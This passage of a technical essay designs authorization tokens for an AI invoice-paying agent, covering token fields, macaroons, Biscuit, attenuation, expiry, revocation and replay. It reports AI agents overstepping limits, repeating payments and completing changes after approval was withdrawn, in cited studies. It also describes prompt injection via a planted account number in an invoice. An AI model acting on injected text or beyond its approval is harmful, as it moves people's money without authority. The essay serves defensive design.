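  "cnf": { "jwk": { "kty": "OKP", "crv": "Ed25519", "x": "..." } },
  "del_depth": 0,
  "del_max_depth": 0,
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "attenuating_agent_token",
    "tools": {
      "create_payment": {
        "account":  { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "..." },
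        "amount":   { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": 180 },
        "currency": { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "EUR" },
        "invoice":  { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "2026-0417" }
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `iss` | The issuer, here the company's own |
| `jti` | The token's identifier, which leads to the issuance record and from there to AU-311 and ID-17 |
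| `iat`, `exp` | Issue time and expiry, in seconds since 1970. Here they are 10:02 and 10:07 on 20 April 2026 |
| `aud` | The audience, here the payment provider |
| `max_uses` | The number of payments the token allows |
| `cnf` | The holder's public key. Invoice Pay keeps the matching private key |
| `del_depth`, `del_max_depth` | How many times holders have passed the permission on, and how many times they may. With both at zero, Invoice Pay can't pass it on |
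| `tools` | The permitted operations. `create_payment` is the provider's operation, which Invoice Pay calls after the model calls `pay_invoice` |
| `account`, `amount`, `currency`, `invoice` | The limits on each argument |

The issuer puts these fields in a JSON Web Token (JWT), a common format, with a header that names the signature algorithm. It then signs the header and fields together. The token isn't encrypted, so anyone who sees it can read the supplier's account number.

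Niyikiza's draft format has no field for limiting the number of uses, and a service that follows it must ignore any top-level field it doesn't recognize. A provider that implemented only the draft would accept this token but ignore `max_uses`, so the company and the provider have to agree on the field beforehand. Argument limits are safer because the provider must refuse the call if it doesn't recognize a type of limit.

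### Checking a call

The enforcement point here is the payment provider, or a broker in front of it if the provider accepts only API keys. It needs the issuer's public key, an accurate clock and a list of tokens already used, but it doesn't need to contact the issuer. The steps below adapt Niyikiza's algorithm to a single token and add checks for the two extra fields.

1. The header names an algorithm that the provider accepts and that suits the issuer's key. The provider must refuse a token whose header gives the algorithm as "none", because such a token has no signature.
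2. The signature verifies under the issuer's public key. Only then does the provider read the fields, so a stranger can't attack the software that reads them with a malformed token.
3. The token hasn't expired, its issue time isn't more than about 30 seconds in the future, and its lifetime is within the provider's maximum.
4. The audience is this provider.
5. The requested operation is in the token.
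6. The call contains every argument that the token names and no others, and each value is within its limit.
7. A fresh signature shows that the caller holds the private key matching `cnf`, and that signature covers this call.
8. The token has a use left. The provider records the use before it sends the money.

The count comes last so that a request that fails another check doesn't use up the token.

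| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| 10:03, 180 EUR to Example Supplies for invoice 2026-0417 | Paid |
| The same, but to an attacker's account | Refused at check 6 |
| The same as the first, with an additional `fee_account` argument | Refused at check 6 |
| The same as the first, without the invoice number | Refused at check 6 |
| The same as the first, signed with another program's key | Refused at check 7 |
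| The same as the first, at 10:08 | Refused at check 3 |

The second row shows the earlier case, where someone planted an account number in the invoice. Invoice Pay would sign the altered call, and the call fails only because the issuer copied the correct account number from the authority record.

The third row shows what Niyikiza calls closed-world mode. Once a token limits any argument of an operation, the provider must refuse arguments that aren't named in the token. Otherwise, an attacker could use an unchecked argument to redirect the money. To leave an argument unrestricted, the issuer has to name it and mark it as a wildcard. But an operation with no limits accepts any arguments, so `"create_payment": {}` would allow any payment to anyone. A programmer could easily misread the empty braces as allowing no payments.

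The provider also has to pay the same account it checked. If it compared `account` with the token but then paid whichever account it saved under the supplier's name, the check would be worthless. Niyikiza leaves this to the service, because the token authorizes the call as presented and the service decides what the values refer to.

### What proof of possession adds

The issuer's signature doesn't show who is presenting the token. Without check 7, the token would be a bearer credential, although a much narrower one than the company's payment key.

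Niyikiza's case for requiring proof is that agents handle tokens carelessly. Tokens can pass through a model's context, the results of tool calls and messages between agents, where other programs can read them. So Invoice Pay signs a short statement for each call with its private key:

```json
{
  "jti": "c980f2a1-...",
  "iat": 1776679380,
  "aat_id": "IS-9042",
  "aat_tool": "create_payment",
  "aat_aud": "https://pay.example",
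  "hta": { "account": "...", "amount": 180, "currency": "EUR", "invoice": "2026-0417" }
}
```

The statement contains its own number and time, a reference to the token, and a copy of the operation and its arguments. Invoice Pay and the provider both put the fields in a standard form first, so that writing 180 as 180.0 doesn't cause a mismatch. The provider verifies the signature with the key in `cnf` and compares the arguments with those in the actual request.

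Someone who copies the token from a log can't produce this statement. If they also copy the statement, they can repeat only the same call, and only for about a minute if the provider accepts clock differences of 30 seconds either way. A minute is too long for a payment, so Niyikiza requires the provider to keep a record of the statements it has accepted. The audience field is optional in the draft. Without it, an attacker could use the statement at another service that accepts the same token and operation, unless the two services share their records.

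OAuth's existing standard for such proofs, DPoP, covers only the type of web request and its address, and the address is the same for a payment of 180 euros and one of 499. This wouldn't matter much for the token above, which fixes the amount. But if a token allowed any payment up to 500 euros, someone who intercepted the request could raise the amount without invalidating the DPoP proof.

Proof of possession doesn't help if an attacker controls Invoice Pay, because the attacker can then have it sign whatever the token permits.

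### Passing on less than you have

The token described so far allows one exact payment. Suppose the employee instead asks the assistant to pay several approved invoices. The issuer gives the assistant one token that covers them all, but the assistant should give Invoice Pay permission for only one payment at a time.

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes three ways to do this. The assistant could make the call itself on Invoice Pay's behalf, much as a broker does. It could ask for a new, narrower token, as in OAuth's token exchange. Or it could derive a narrower token from its own without contacting anyone, which is called attenuation. Attenuation saves a round trip for each step and works while the issuer is offline.

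It also leaves a gap in the issuance records. The issuer doesn't see derived tokens, which Niyikiza presents as an advantage because the issuer has nothing extra to track. But a company that relies on its issuance log to know which credentials exist would find only the assistant's token there. The provider, which receives the derived token, would have to log it.

### Macaroons

Birgisson and colleagues, most of them at Google, built attenuation from HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short value. Nobody can compute the value without the key, and the value doesn't reveal the key. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a single HMAC value that serves as its signature:

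sig(0) = HMAC(root key, identifier)

sig(i+1) = HMAC(sig(i), caveat(i+1))

Suppose the payment provider creates a macaroon for the company's account. The provider keeps the root key and gives the company's issuer the identifier and sig(0).

1. The issuer adds the caveat "amount at most 500" and uses sig(0) as the key to compute sig(1). It gives the assistant the identifier, the caveat and sig(1), but not sig(0).
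2. The assistant adds "account is Example Supplies" and then "amount is 180", and computes sig(2) and sig(3). It gives Invoice Pay the identifier, the three caveats and sig(3).
3. Invoice Pay sends all of this with its payment request. The provider starts from the root key, recomputes the chain and compares the result with sig(3). It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

Invoice Pay can't remove "amount is 180", because it would need sig(2), which it never received and can't work out from sig(3). It can add "amount at most 5,000", but this changes nothing because the request must satisfy every caveat.

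The method is simple enough that *Macaroons Escalated Quickly* gives the signature check in nine lines of Python. López-Alt (2013) studied the method formally and gave security definitions in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*.

A caveat can also require evidence from another service, a feature Birgisson and colleagues consider their main innovation. The provider might pay only if the request includes a fresh statement from the company's approval system that AU-311 is still in force. In their own example, the owner of a private photograph emails a link that works only for people who can prove they belong to a group at an unrelated service.

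Macaroons are bearer credentials, but a caveat can limit who can use them or where. Madden (2024) lists the holder's key, audience and expiry among the ordinary OAuth fields that can serve as caveats.

Checking a macaroon requires the root key, and anyone with that key can also create macaroons, which is a more basic problem for the company. Birgisson and colleagues call this a clear disadvantage compared with public-key systems and outline a public-key variant that avoids it. The shared-key scheme works well when one service creates and checks its own tokens. But if the company's issuer created the payment tokens and shared the root key with the provider, neither could prove in a dispute which of them had created a given token.

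Macaroons seem to have been adopted slowly. *Macaroons Escalated Quickly* describes them as "more talked about than implemented", and Madden's reasons for not using them include the lack of a standard.

### Biscuit

Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) introduced a token that can be narrowed like a macaroon but can use public-key signatures. A Biscuit is a chain of signed blocks. The first block grants rights, and each later block adds checks that a request must pass.

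The issuer signs the token's first block with its root key and includes a new public key in that block. The token also carries the matching private key, which the holder can use to sign another block. That block contains another new public key, and the holder replaces the old private key in the token with the one that matches it. A service that knows the issuer's public key can verify the first block, use the public key in it to verify the second, and so on to the end.

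The assistant's block for Invoice Pay might contain these checks:

```
check if account("Example Supplies");
check if amount(180);
```

Invoice Pay can't remove the block, because that would require the private key that the assistant deleted when adding it. A holder can also seal a token so that nobody can add more blocks.

The provider can check a Biscuit without being able to create one, which solves the shared-key problem. According to the Biscuit library documentation, *Auth Biscuit*, the token is still a bearer token. The temporary keys control who can add blocks, but the token contains the latest key, so using that key doesn't prove who the holder is.

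The checks are written in a logic language, so they can express rules that involve several facts at once, but every service that accepts Biscuits has to run an engine for that language. *Agent Delegation Chain*, an IETF draft from September 2026, cites the engine and Biscuit's own data format as reasons to build on OAuth's formats instead.

### Attenuating Authorization Tokens

Niyikiza's draft also builds on OAuth. It is an individual proposal that no IETF working group has adopted, and Niyikiza works for Tenuo, a vendor that supplies the reference implementation. The first version appeared in March 2026. Version 01 replaced it on 15 June and expires on 17 December 2026. It made some substantial changes, so the design probably hasn't settled yet.

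In this design, a narrower token is a complete new token. The assistant copies the structure of its own, tightens the limits, puts Invoice Pay's public key in `cnf`, and signs the result with its own private key. Invoice Pay presents both tokens, together with a proof of possession for the last one. For each parent and child in the chain, the provider checks that:

- the child's signature verifies under the key in the parent's `cnf`, so only the parent's holder could have made the child;
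- the child's depth is exactly one more than the parent's and within the parent's limit;
- the child doesn't expire after the parent;
- the child permits no operation or argument value that the parent doesn't;
- the child contains a hash of the parent.

The last line of AU-311 lets the assistant pass the permission to Invoice Pay "and no further". The issuer can express this by setting the depth limit, `del_max_depth`, to 1. The assistant's token has depth 0 and Invoice Pay's has depth 1, so the provider would refuse any token that Invoice Pay derived. A holder can lower the limit for later holders in the chain but can't raise it.

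The parent hash identifies the exact token from which a child was derived. The signature ties the child only to the parent's holder, who can have several tokens. Suppose the assistant has one token for April's invoices and another for an audit, both of which allow the same payment, and it derives a child from the April token. Without the hash, someone could present that child with the audit token as its parent, and every other check might succeed. The payment would be no larger, but the records would attribute it to the wrong task, and cancelling the April permission might not stop it.

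Niyikiza's March version also had two types of token. A delegation token let its holder derive further tokens but not make calls, and an execution token let its holder make calls. Whenever the type changed along the chain, the key had to change too. This was meant to stop an attacker who took over a planning agent from using its key to call tools directly. The protection was probably weaker than it sounded, because such an attacker could generate a new key pair and derive an execution token for it, and none of the checks would reveal that the same program held both keys. The June version has a single type of token and only recommends separate keys for planning and for calling tools.

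The March version allowed issuers to write limits as text patterns or in an expression language called CEL, and Niyikiza's own example shows the risk. Suppose a token has the limit `amount < 10000`, and its holder derives this one:

```
(amount < 10000) && true || amount < 1000000
```

The new limit allows any amount below 1,000,000, a hundred times the original ceiling, because `&&` (and) binds more tightly than `||` (or). A careless check would still accept it as narrower because it begins with the old limit. The March version required the provider to count brackets to prevent this. The June version removes CEL, patterns and general negation from the core format and keeps simple limits such as exact values, lists and numerical ranges. These limits are less expressive than Biscuit's logic language, but a program can compare them reliably.

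The evidence for these rules is still preliminary. Niyikiza describes the comparison of permissions as the new part of the design and says its formal verification is unfinished. An automated search of cases with up to eight limits and eight values found no counterexamples. That supports the rules, but it doesn't rule out mistakes in a particular provider's software.

A chain of two or more tokens often won't fit in a request's headers, because one token typically takes 1 to 4 kilobytes and many web servers accept only 4 to 8 kilobytes of headers. Niyikiza advises sending the chain in the body of the request. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) proposes a similar chain but puts it in a header, which could work if each link is small.

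*Agent Delegation Chain* is meant to converge with Niyikiza's draft, and Hassan also requires the service to check every link in the chain, not only the last. If the provider checked only the last token, it would accept a broader one signed by Invoice Pay.

### The parent token stays valid

In Niyikiza's chain, Invoice Pay receives the assistant's broader token along with its own. Neil Madden objected to this design on the OAuth working group's mailing list in June 2026, asking what would stop Invoice Pay from using the broader token. With macaroons, the recipient never gets the broader version, because adding a caveat replaces the old signature.

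Niki Aimable Niyikiza (2026) replied that Invoice Pay has a copy of the assistant's token but not the assistant's private key, so it can't produce the proof of possession. The parent token stays valid on purpose, because the assistant may need to derive tokens for other tools. Niyikiza conceded that the design lacks this property of macaroons, and that someone who steals a holder's key can use that holder's token until it expires or somebody cancels it.

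This seems an acceptable tradeoff as long as the provider always requires the proof. If a programmer left out check 7, each derived token would arrive with a usable copy of every broader token above it. The same mistake with macaroons would expose only the narrow token.

### From 500 euros to 180

"Pay approved invoices up to 500 euros" isn't yet something that a provider can check, because the provider doesn't know which invoices the company has approved. The issuer has to replace the word "approved" with a list. Suppose the employee has approved three invoices from three suppliers. The assistant's token and the one it derives for Invoice Pay would then contain these limits:

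| Argument | Assistant's token | Invoice Pay's token | Why the provider accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `account` | One of three suppliers' accounts | Exactly Example Supplies' account | The account is on the list |
| `amount` | More than 0, at most 500 | Exactly 180 | 180 is in the range |
| `currency` | Exactly EUR | Exactly EUR | The values are identical |
| `invoice` | One of three invoice numbers | Exactly 2026-0417 | The number is on the list |

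The lower bound on the amount is useful because a range with only a maximum of 500 would also accept minus 180, which some payment systems might treat as a refund. The range also applies only if the amount is a number. In the model's call to `pay_invoice`, the amount was the text "180.00", so Invoice Pay has to convert it before calling the provider.

Suppose Invoice Pay holds the narrow token and tries to derive the broad one, and the depth limit allows another step. Invoice Pay can sign the new token, but the provider refuses the chain. Niyikiza's rules list which types of limit can replace which others. A range can't replace an exact value, and a list of three accounts can't replace a single account. Leaving out `currency` would also fail, because the child must name the same arguments as the parent.

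The rules are stricter than necessary. A range from 180 to 180 permits the same payments as the value 180, but the provider must refuse it because that pair of types isn't on the list. This may occasionally block a harmless token, but it means different services reach the same answer and none has to interpret what a limit means.

When the provider checks a call against the assistant's broad token, it checks each argument separately, so nothing ties an invoice to its own supplier and amount. The token would permit a payment of 500 euros to the second supplier for the first supplier's invoice. Niyikiza's format can combine several limits on one argument, but it has no built-in way to link limits on different arguments. Biscuit's logic language could express such a link.

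The derived token closes this gap if the assistant fills it in correctly. But if planted text misleads the model, the assistant might derive a token to pay 500 euros to the wrong approved supplier. That token would be narrower than its parent, and the provider would accept it. Niyikiza acknowledges that a misdirected agent can narrow a token in a way that helps an attacker. The host's ordinary software should therefore take the values from the authority record, not the model's output.

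The draft also doesn't prevent the assistant from deriving several tokens for the same invoice. The provider would have to notice that they share an invoice number.

### Should the token name anyone?

The token for the 180-euro payment contains a key but no names. Niyikiza deliberately leaves out `sub`, the field that identified the employee in the token-exchange example. The key in `cnf` already identifies the holder, who must prove control of it. A `sub` field would add a second identity that no check verifies, and anyone who derived a token could put any name there. Services that need a readable name can add their own field.

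Subramanian and Sengupta, in their September 2026 proposal, include the agent's identity in every token and sign it with the identity of whoever grants the permission. Their reasons are mostly about what happens between organizations:

- An agent can prove that it is the one the user meant to authorize.
- A service such as a bank can recognize its own customer at the start of the chain.
- A payment company needs to know that whoever issued a token can't later deny having done so.
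- The tokens leave a record of who authorized each step.

A key without a name can meet the first of these needs just as well. Niyikiza requires proof of the holder's key for every call, whereas Subramanian and Sengupta say only that a service may ask for proof of identity. The other three needs depend on somebody knowing whose key it is. If the company's issuer signs a token with a key that the provider has on file, the company can't easily deny having signed it. A signature from an unfamiliar key is equally valid, but nobody knows whom to hold responsible. Niyikiza leaves each deployment to link keys to people and organizations.

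Niyikiza also seems to overlook part of the purpose of `sub`. The key in `cnf` identifies Invoice Pay, but `sub` would normally identify the employee or company behind the payment, and Invoice Pay cannot prove who that is. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) records the two identities separately, using the same `act` and `sub` fields as token exchange. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a record of each delegation so that an auditor can trace the whole chain.

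Putting names in tokens reduces privacy. Every service that receives a token can read it, so a hotel would learn from a chain of named tokens which other agents a traveller uses. To limit this, the user's software in Subramanian and Sengupta's design presents a different identifier to each service, so that the hotel and the airline can't easily match their records. Leaving out names reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since anyone who sees the same key twice can link the two calls.

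Holders could write false names into derived tokens, but not into the first token in a chain, because the issuer signs that one after checking the authority record. The issuer could therefore put the employee's identifier in the first token, and the provider could ignore names anywhere else. Invoice Pay has to present the whole chain, so the provider would always see that identifier.

For this payment, the company probably doesn't need even that. Its own investigators can use the number IS-9042 to find the tool and the employee, while the provider learns only that the company's issuer authorized the payment. The provider would need the employee's identity if it enforced limits on each employee or had to settle a dispute without relying on the company's records.

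## How long should a token last, and what can expiry not prevent?

The token for the 180-euro payment lasts five minutes, but no standard requires that number. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends short-lived access tokens but doesn't specify a lifetime. According to Arcade, an MCP vendor, an MCP access token might last 15 minutes or an hour. A shorter lifetime leaves a thief less time to use a stolen token but means more work for the issuer, and both effects are easy to calculate.

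Suppose every token lasts for a time T, and a thief copies one at a random moment. The thief can use it for T at most and T/2 on average. If N programs always hold a current token, the issuer has to create N/T tokens per unit of time. For 2,000 holders:

| Lifetime | Thief's average time | Thief's maximum time | New tokens per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 250 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2,000 |
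| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 24,000 (about 6.7 a second) |

The average exposure multiplied by the issuing rate is always N/2, so halving one doubles the other. Even 6.7 tokens a second is a modest load for a server, but real requests arrive less steadily. If all 2,000 programs start at nine o'clock, they will also renew together unless the issuer varies the lifetimes a little.

The calculation applies to bearer tokens, or to tokens stolen with their keys. It also assumes the theft happens at a random point in the token's lifetime. Malicious code that copies each token on arrival can use it for nearly the full lifetime T, and an attacker inside Invoice Pay can request new tokens. For single-payment tokens, the issuer's load depends on the number of payments, so a short lifetime adds almost no load.

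A minute also matters more for a fast program. Parakhin (2026) points out in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* that a person making one request a second can make 60 unauthorized requests in a minute, while an agent making 100 a second can make 6,000.

### Cancelling a token early

The company may not want to wait even five minutes for a token to expire. Surapani and colleagues list events that should trigger revocation for an agent, including the end of its task, a change of model or prompt, a leaked credential, an unusual pattern of calls and a detected prompt injection. The provider can learn of a revocation in several ways.

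| Method | Delay after cancellation | Load | If the issuer is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for expiry | Up to the token's lifetime | One new token per holder per lifetime | Current tokens work until they expire, and nobody gets new ones |
| Download a revocation list at intervals | Up to one interval | One download per service per interval | The service must rely on an old list or refuse calls |
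| Push a message to every service | The time the message takes | One message per service per cancellation | Cancellations don't arrive, and services may not notice |
| Check online at every call | Almost none | One query per call | The service must refuse calls or accept them unchecked |

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines the standard online check. The service sends the token to the authorization server, which replies whether the token is active. "Active" usually means that this server issued the token, that it hasn't expired or been revoked, and that it is valid at the service asking. The service can reuse the reply for a while to reduce load, but it may then accept a token that has since been revoked.

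Subramanian and Sengupta consider revocation extremely hard, or even impossible, if services check tokens entirely offline. They think the extra delay of an online check is usually acceptable. For systems that want to avoid a central checking service, they suggest three alternatives:

- Tokens could last about five minutes, with cancellation taking effect when a holder tries to renew.
- The service could check every token in the delegation chain for cancellation, which takes longer as the chain grows.
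- The issuer could publish a cryptographic accumulator, a short value that represents the whole set of valid tokens. Each token carries a proof that it belongs to the set, and the proof fails once the issuer removes the token. They warn that the cryptography is complex to manage.

A revocation list is of little use for five-minute payment tokens unless the provider downloads it much more often than every five minutes. It is more useful for things that last, such as a blocked tool version or a stolen signing key.

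Parakhin, who works at the identity company Okta, compared four methods in a simulation. An agent made 100 calls per tick, the simulation's unit of time, and the authority revoked its permission at the start. The agent made 6,000 unauthorized calls with a credential that expired after 60 ticks, 2,400 with a check every 23 ticks, 500 when a pushed cancellation took 5 ticks to arrive, and 50 with a credential that allowed only 50 calls before renewal.

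These results follow from the settings. A token lifetime of 5 ticks would have worked as well as the pushed message. The figure of 2,400 assumes a network delay of 1 tick. With the 5-tick delay assumed for the pushed message, the same formula gives 2,800. In another scenario with ten slower agents, the use limit allowed an average of 32.3 unauthorized calls, slightly more than the 29.9 under expiry.

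A use limit is therefore most valuable for fast programs. It also works when the issuer is unreachable, because the agent can make only the calls it has left. But Parakhin's published algorithm stores the count with the agent, and a compromised agent could ignore it, so the service should keep the count instead. If several services accept the same token, they need to share a single count.

### Clocks and queues

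An expiry time is only as precise as the clocks used to set and check it. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* that if two services' clocks are each within ε of the true time, a permission with lifetime T can last up to T + 2ε. This maximum occurs when the issuer's clock is ε ahead and the provider's is ε behind.

If the issuer's and verifier's clocks can each be wrong by up to 30 seconds, a five-minute token could last anywhere from four to six minutes, which is probably tolerable. A ten-second token could last 70 seconds or arrive already expired, so very short lifetimes require well-synchronized clocks.

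The holder also needs time to use the token. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, 16 workers shared a client program, and almost none of their requests finished within a limit of 100 milliseconds. The median delay between getting a permission and using it was 342 milliseconds, mostly because of the client program rather than the services. When each worker had its own process, the delay fell to about 21 milliseconds, and over 95% of requests to change separate records finished in time.

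### How a refresh token can undo a short lifetime

OAuth servers often issue a refresh token alongside the access token so that users don't have to log in again every 15 minutes. The refresh token lasts longer, and a client can exchange it for new access tokens without involving the user. The Agentic AI Foundation expects refresh tokens to be especially important for agents, which may keep working long after the user has left.

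If the access token lasts five minutes and the refresh token lasts 90 days, someone who steals the refresh token may have access for 90 days. The IETF's security guidance for OAuth calls refresh tokens an attractive target because they represent all the access the client received.

The risk is greatest for clients that can't keep a password secret, such as an app on a user's laptop. For these "public clients", the IETF requires the authorization server either to tie the refresh token to a key the client holds or to use rotation, while MCP requires rotation.

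Under rotation, every refresh returns a new refresh token and cancels the old one. If a thief and the real client both use the same token, whichever uses it second will be presenting a cancelled token. The server can't determine which of them is the thief, so it also cancels the current refresh token, and the real client has to get authorization again.

Rotation reveals a theft only when both the thief and the expense assistant try to refresh. If the assistant has finished its work, the thief could keep renewing access until the assistant next tries. The IETF also recommends that refresh tokens expire after a period of inactivity, but the thief's renewals would count as activity.

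Until recently, MCP clients handled refresh tokens inconsistently. Dawson (2026), in *OIDC-Flavored Refresh Token Guidance*, found that major clients, including Cursor, Claude and VS Code, weren't explicitly requesting them. Some users had to log in often, and some authorization servers might give long-lived tokens to clients that couldn't store them safely. The guidance, now final, lets a client state that it supports refresh tokens and request one, but the server decides whether to issue it. Dawson warns that a malicious client could make the same statement to get long-lived access.

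Invoice Pay doesn't need a refresh token for the payment provider, because the issuer checks ID-17 and AU-311 again for every payment token. If the issuer skipped these checks and renewed a token merely because the previous one was valid, a series of five-minute tokens would amount to a permanent one.

### Two payments from one approval

Suppose the provider pays Example Supplies at 10:03 but its reply gets lost. With no confirmation of the payment, the assistant calls `pay_invoice` again. Invoice Pay requests another token, and the issuer creates IS-9043. Each token allows one payment and Invoice Pay uses each once, but the supplier gets two payments totaling 360 euros.

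*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this semantic replay. The researchers tested how often agents cause it by giving models from three families 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and credential changes. They paired each action with each of four kinds of uncertain outcome and ran every combination three times, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agents proposed an equivalent call again in 4,036 runs, or 39.8%.

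| What happened after the first call | Runs with a repeated call |
|---|---|
| The acknowledgement got lost | 58.0% |
| The call timed out | 46.0% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31.0% |
| The agent delegated the task or restarted | 24.0% |

The rates for the three model families ranged from 36% to 44%. The researchers deliberately made the situations uncertain, so these rates don't measure how often agents repeat payments in normal use. A repeated call also isn't necessarily a mistake by the model, since retrying after a timeout is often sensible and ordinary software does it too.

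Single-use tokens didn't help, because the issuer tracked each token but not the approval behind it. It refused a used token but created a new one for every repeated request. SUDP, the protocol in which a custodian holds the payment key, had the same gap in this test. It blocked a second use of the same grant but allowed a new grant from the same confirmation.

The issuer could mark AU-311 as used when it creates the first token, but if that token got lost, nobody could pay the invoice. If the issuer instead waited for confirmation of the payment, a lost confirmation would let it create a second token. CapLease, by Xu and colleagues, avoids both problems by keeping a durable record of each approval and how much of it remains.

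The record identifies the user, the operation, its full arguments and the resource it affects. It also contains an identifier for the employee's confirmation and the number of permitted uses. The database allows only one record for each combination of action and confirmation, so a repeated request returns the existing record instead of creating a new permission. Restarting or changing the agent doesn't create a new permission either.

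Each permitted use then goes through three states:

1. **Issued.** The use is available. The employee can still withdraw it.
2. **Prepared.** A program has claimed the use and is about to act. The database makes this change in a single step, so if eight programs try at once, only one succeeds. CapLease also computes a fixed key for this use from the record's identifier, the number of the use and the tool's name.
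3. **Committed.** The service has performed the action and returned a receipt with the same key.

If Invoice Pay crashes after the Prepared step, it has no record of whether the money moved, so it sends the payment request again with the same key. The provider recognizes the key and returns the earlier result without paying twice. Engineers call such an operation idempotent.

CapLease can limit how many uses it admits, but a retry after a crash could still pay the supplier twice unless the provider recognizes repeated keys. Xu and colleagues saw duplicate effects when they used a service that didn't recognize them. They found none with a service that did, in 12,000 tests that killed and restarted the software at different points.

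The CapLease paper also compares its system with a plain server ledger that has the same records and state changes. CapLease gives the program a signed document describing the permission, while the ledger keeps the details on the server and gives the program only a reference. Both blocked every repeated action across 282 workflows, so the protection comes from the stored record rather than the form of the token. CapLease's signed document may still be convenient when separate components need to read the limits.

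For the invoice, the company should therefore count uses against AU-311 and treat `max_uses` in each token as only a secondary limit. It could probably add this count to its existing authority database without a new token format.

The record has to match equivalent calls even if a model words them differently. With rules written for each tool, the share of equivalent calls that were missed fell from 13.9% to 0.9%, and the rules didn't merge any of the 324 pairs of calls with different effects. The confirmation also needs an identifier that stays the same when the approval page reloads. Otherwise, one decision by the employee could become two permissions. Restoring an old database backup could also make a used approval available again.

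### When permission ends before the payment

A use count doesn't help if the approval is no longer valid. Suppose the employee withdraws AU-311 at 10:03, just after Invoice Pay receives its token. The token's signature and amount are still correct and it hasn't expired, so the provider pays.

Santos-Grueiro proposes a stricter rule called commit-time authorization. At the moment an effect becomes permanent, at least one complete and current justification must authorize that exact effect. A justification has five parts:

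- a live permission, such as an approval that nobody has withdrawn;
- current premises, meaning the facts on which the approval depended;
- completed dependencies, such as a required review;
- a match between the approved effect and the one about to happen;
- an eligible path, which excludes a cancelled branch of the work, for example.

The parts must all belong to the same justification. Suppose the employee approves payment to the account on file for Example Supplies, and the supplier then changes banks. The employee approves payment to the new account but later withdraws that approval. The first approval is still live, and the new account is current. Software that checked these two facts separately would pay the new account, although no live approval covers that payment.

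Santos-Grueiro found 17 published and fixed security flaws in three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, in which an approval didn't cover what the agent did. In one, OpenClaw ran a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it. Only five of the flaws involved a change after approval. In the other 12, the approval had never covered the action, for instance because the approval screen hid some of the arguments. Thirteen of the 17 flaws were in OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't show how common the problem is.

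In the main test of agent behaviour, five models performed 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change. Their instructions allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The table shows how many runs completed the task through an unauthorized change when the service didn't check whether the approval was still valid.

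| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

(Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some requests.)

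The first column partly reflects the test's design, because the agent had no way to discover some changes. Notices worked well for the stronger models. A status tool helped much less because most models often didn't use it after the change, although GPT did in 34 of 36 runs. Even a careful agent can't react to a withdrawal that comes after its last check.

Checking the approval again just before the payment shortens the gap between check and payment but doesn't eliminate it. In tests with separate approval and ticket services, a recheck caught approvals that the owner had already withdrawn but missed those withdrawn immediately after the recheck. Making the check and the action a single step solves this, because nothing can change between them. A service that stores both the approval and the resource can do this with a database lock.

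The payment provider doesn't store AU-311, so it can't lock it. For such cases, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a reservation, a short-lived, single-use permission for the exact effect. The service making the change uses up the reservation in the same step. This system, CommitGate, refused withdrawn approvals in both situations where the recheck was tested, including the one the recheck missed.

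If the employee withdraws the approval after the approval service has issued the reservation, the reservation still works until it expires. Santos-Grueiro tested this case only in simulated time. Completely preventing the use of a reservation after withdrawal requires a way to cancel reservations or a way for both services to commit together.

The token for the 180-euro payment is already much like a reservation, since it allows one exact payment and expires. The company could shorten the gap by issuing it only when Invoice Pay is ready to pay, with a lifetime of perhaps 30 seconds if the clocks are accurate enough. The employee would then have to accept that the payment might still go through up to 30 seconds after they withdraw permission.

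### What neither a lifetime nor a use count controls

A token's lifetime limits how long a stolen or withdrawn permission keeps working. A use count limits how many times one approval can take effect, but only if it covers every token issued for that approval. Neither limits how much harm a single use can do.

Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker with 50 calls left could choose the 50 most damaging ones. Fifty payments of 500 euros come to 25,000 euros, and a single payment without a ceiling could empty the account, so the company also needs limits on amounts and payees. Revocation doesn't erase information an agent has already read, such as 50 customer records.

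Work that has already started can also outlast the token. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an agent that puts a job in a queue and makes a reservation with a service. Even after a controller successfully cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and detects that the agent's process has exited, another program can still pick up the job and complete the action.

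The protocol first retires the original permission so nobody can issue new credentials under it. Every service involved then blocks further actions under that permission and reports what it had already accepted. The protocol also compares the messages that services sent with those they received, in case a job was in transit. Work under a separate, valid permission can continue.

The result is "quiescent" if no further effects are possible, "not quiescent" if some are, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing. A service that doesn't respond never counts as stopped. In a small set of tests, a scheduled action still went through after cancellation alone and after the permission was retired without barriers. With both measures in place, the service refused it. Zhu and Wang don't try to reverse anything that a service accepted before its barrier, so if the provider has already paid Example Supplies,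 the company has to ask for its money back.

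## What can a compromised tool still do?

An attacker may still steal a token, break into the server that runs Invoice Pay, or mislead the assistant that calls it. The harm depends mainly on where the attacker is. The table compares four attackers, assuming that the payment provider makes every check described so far.

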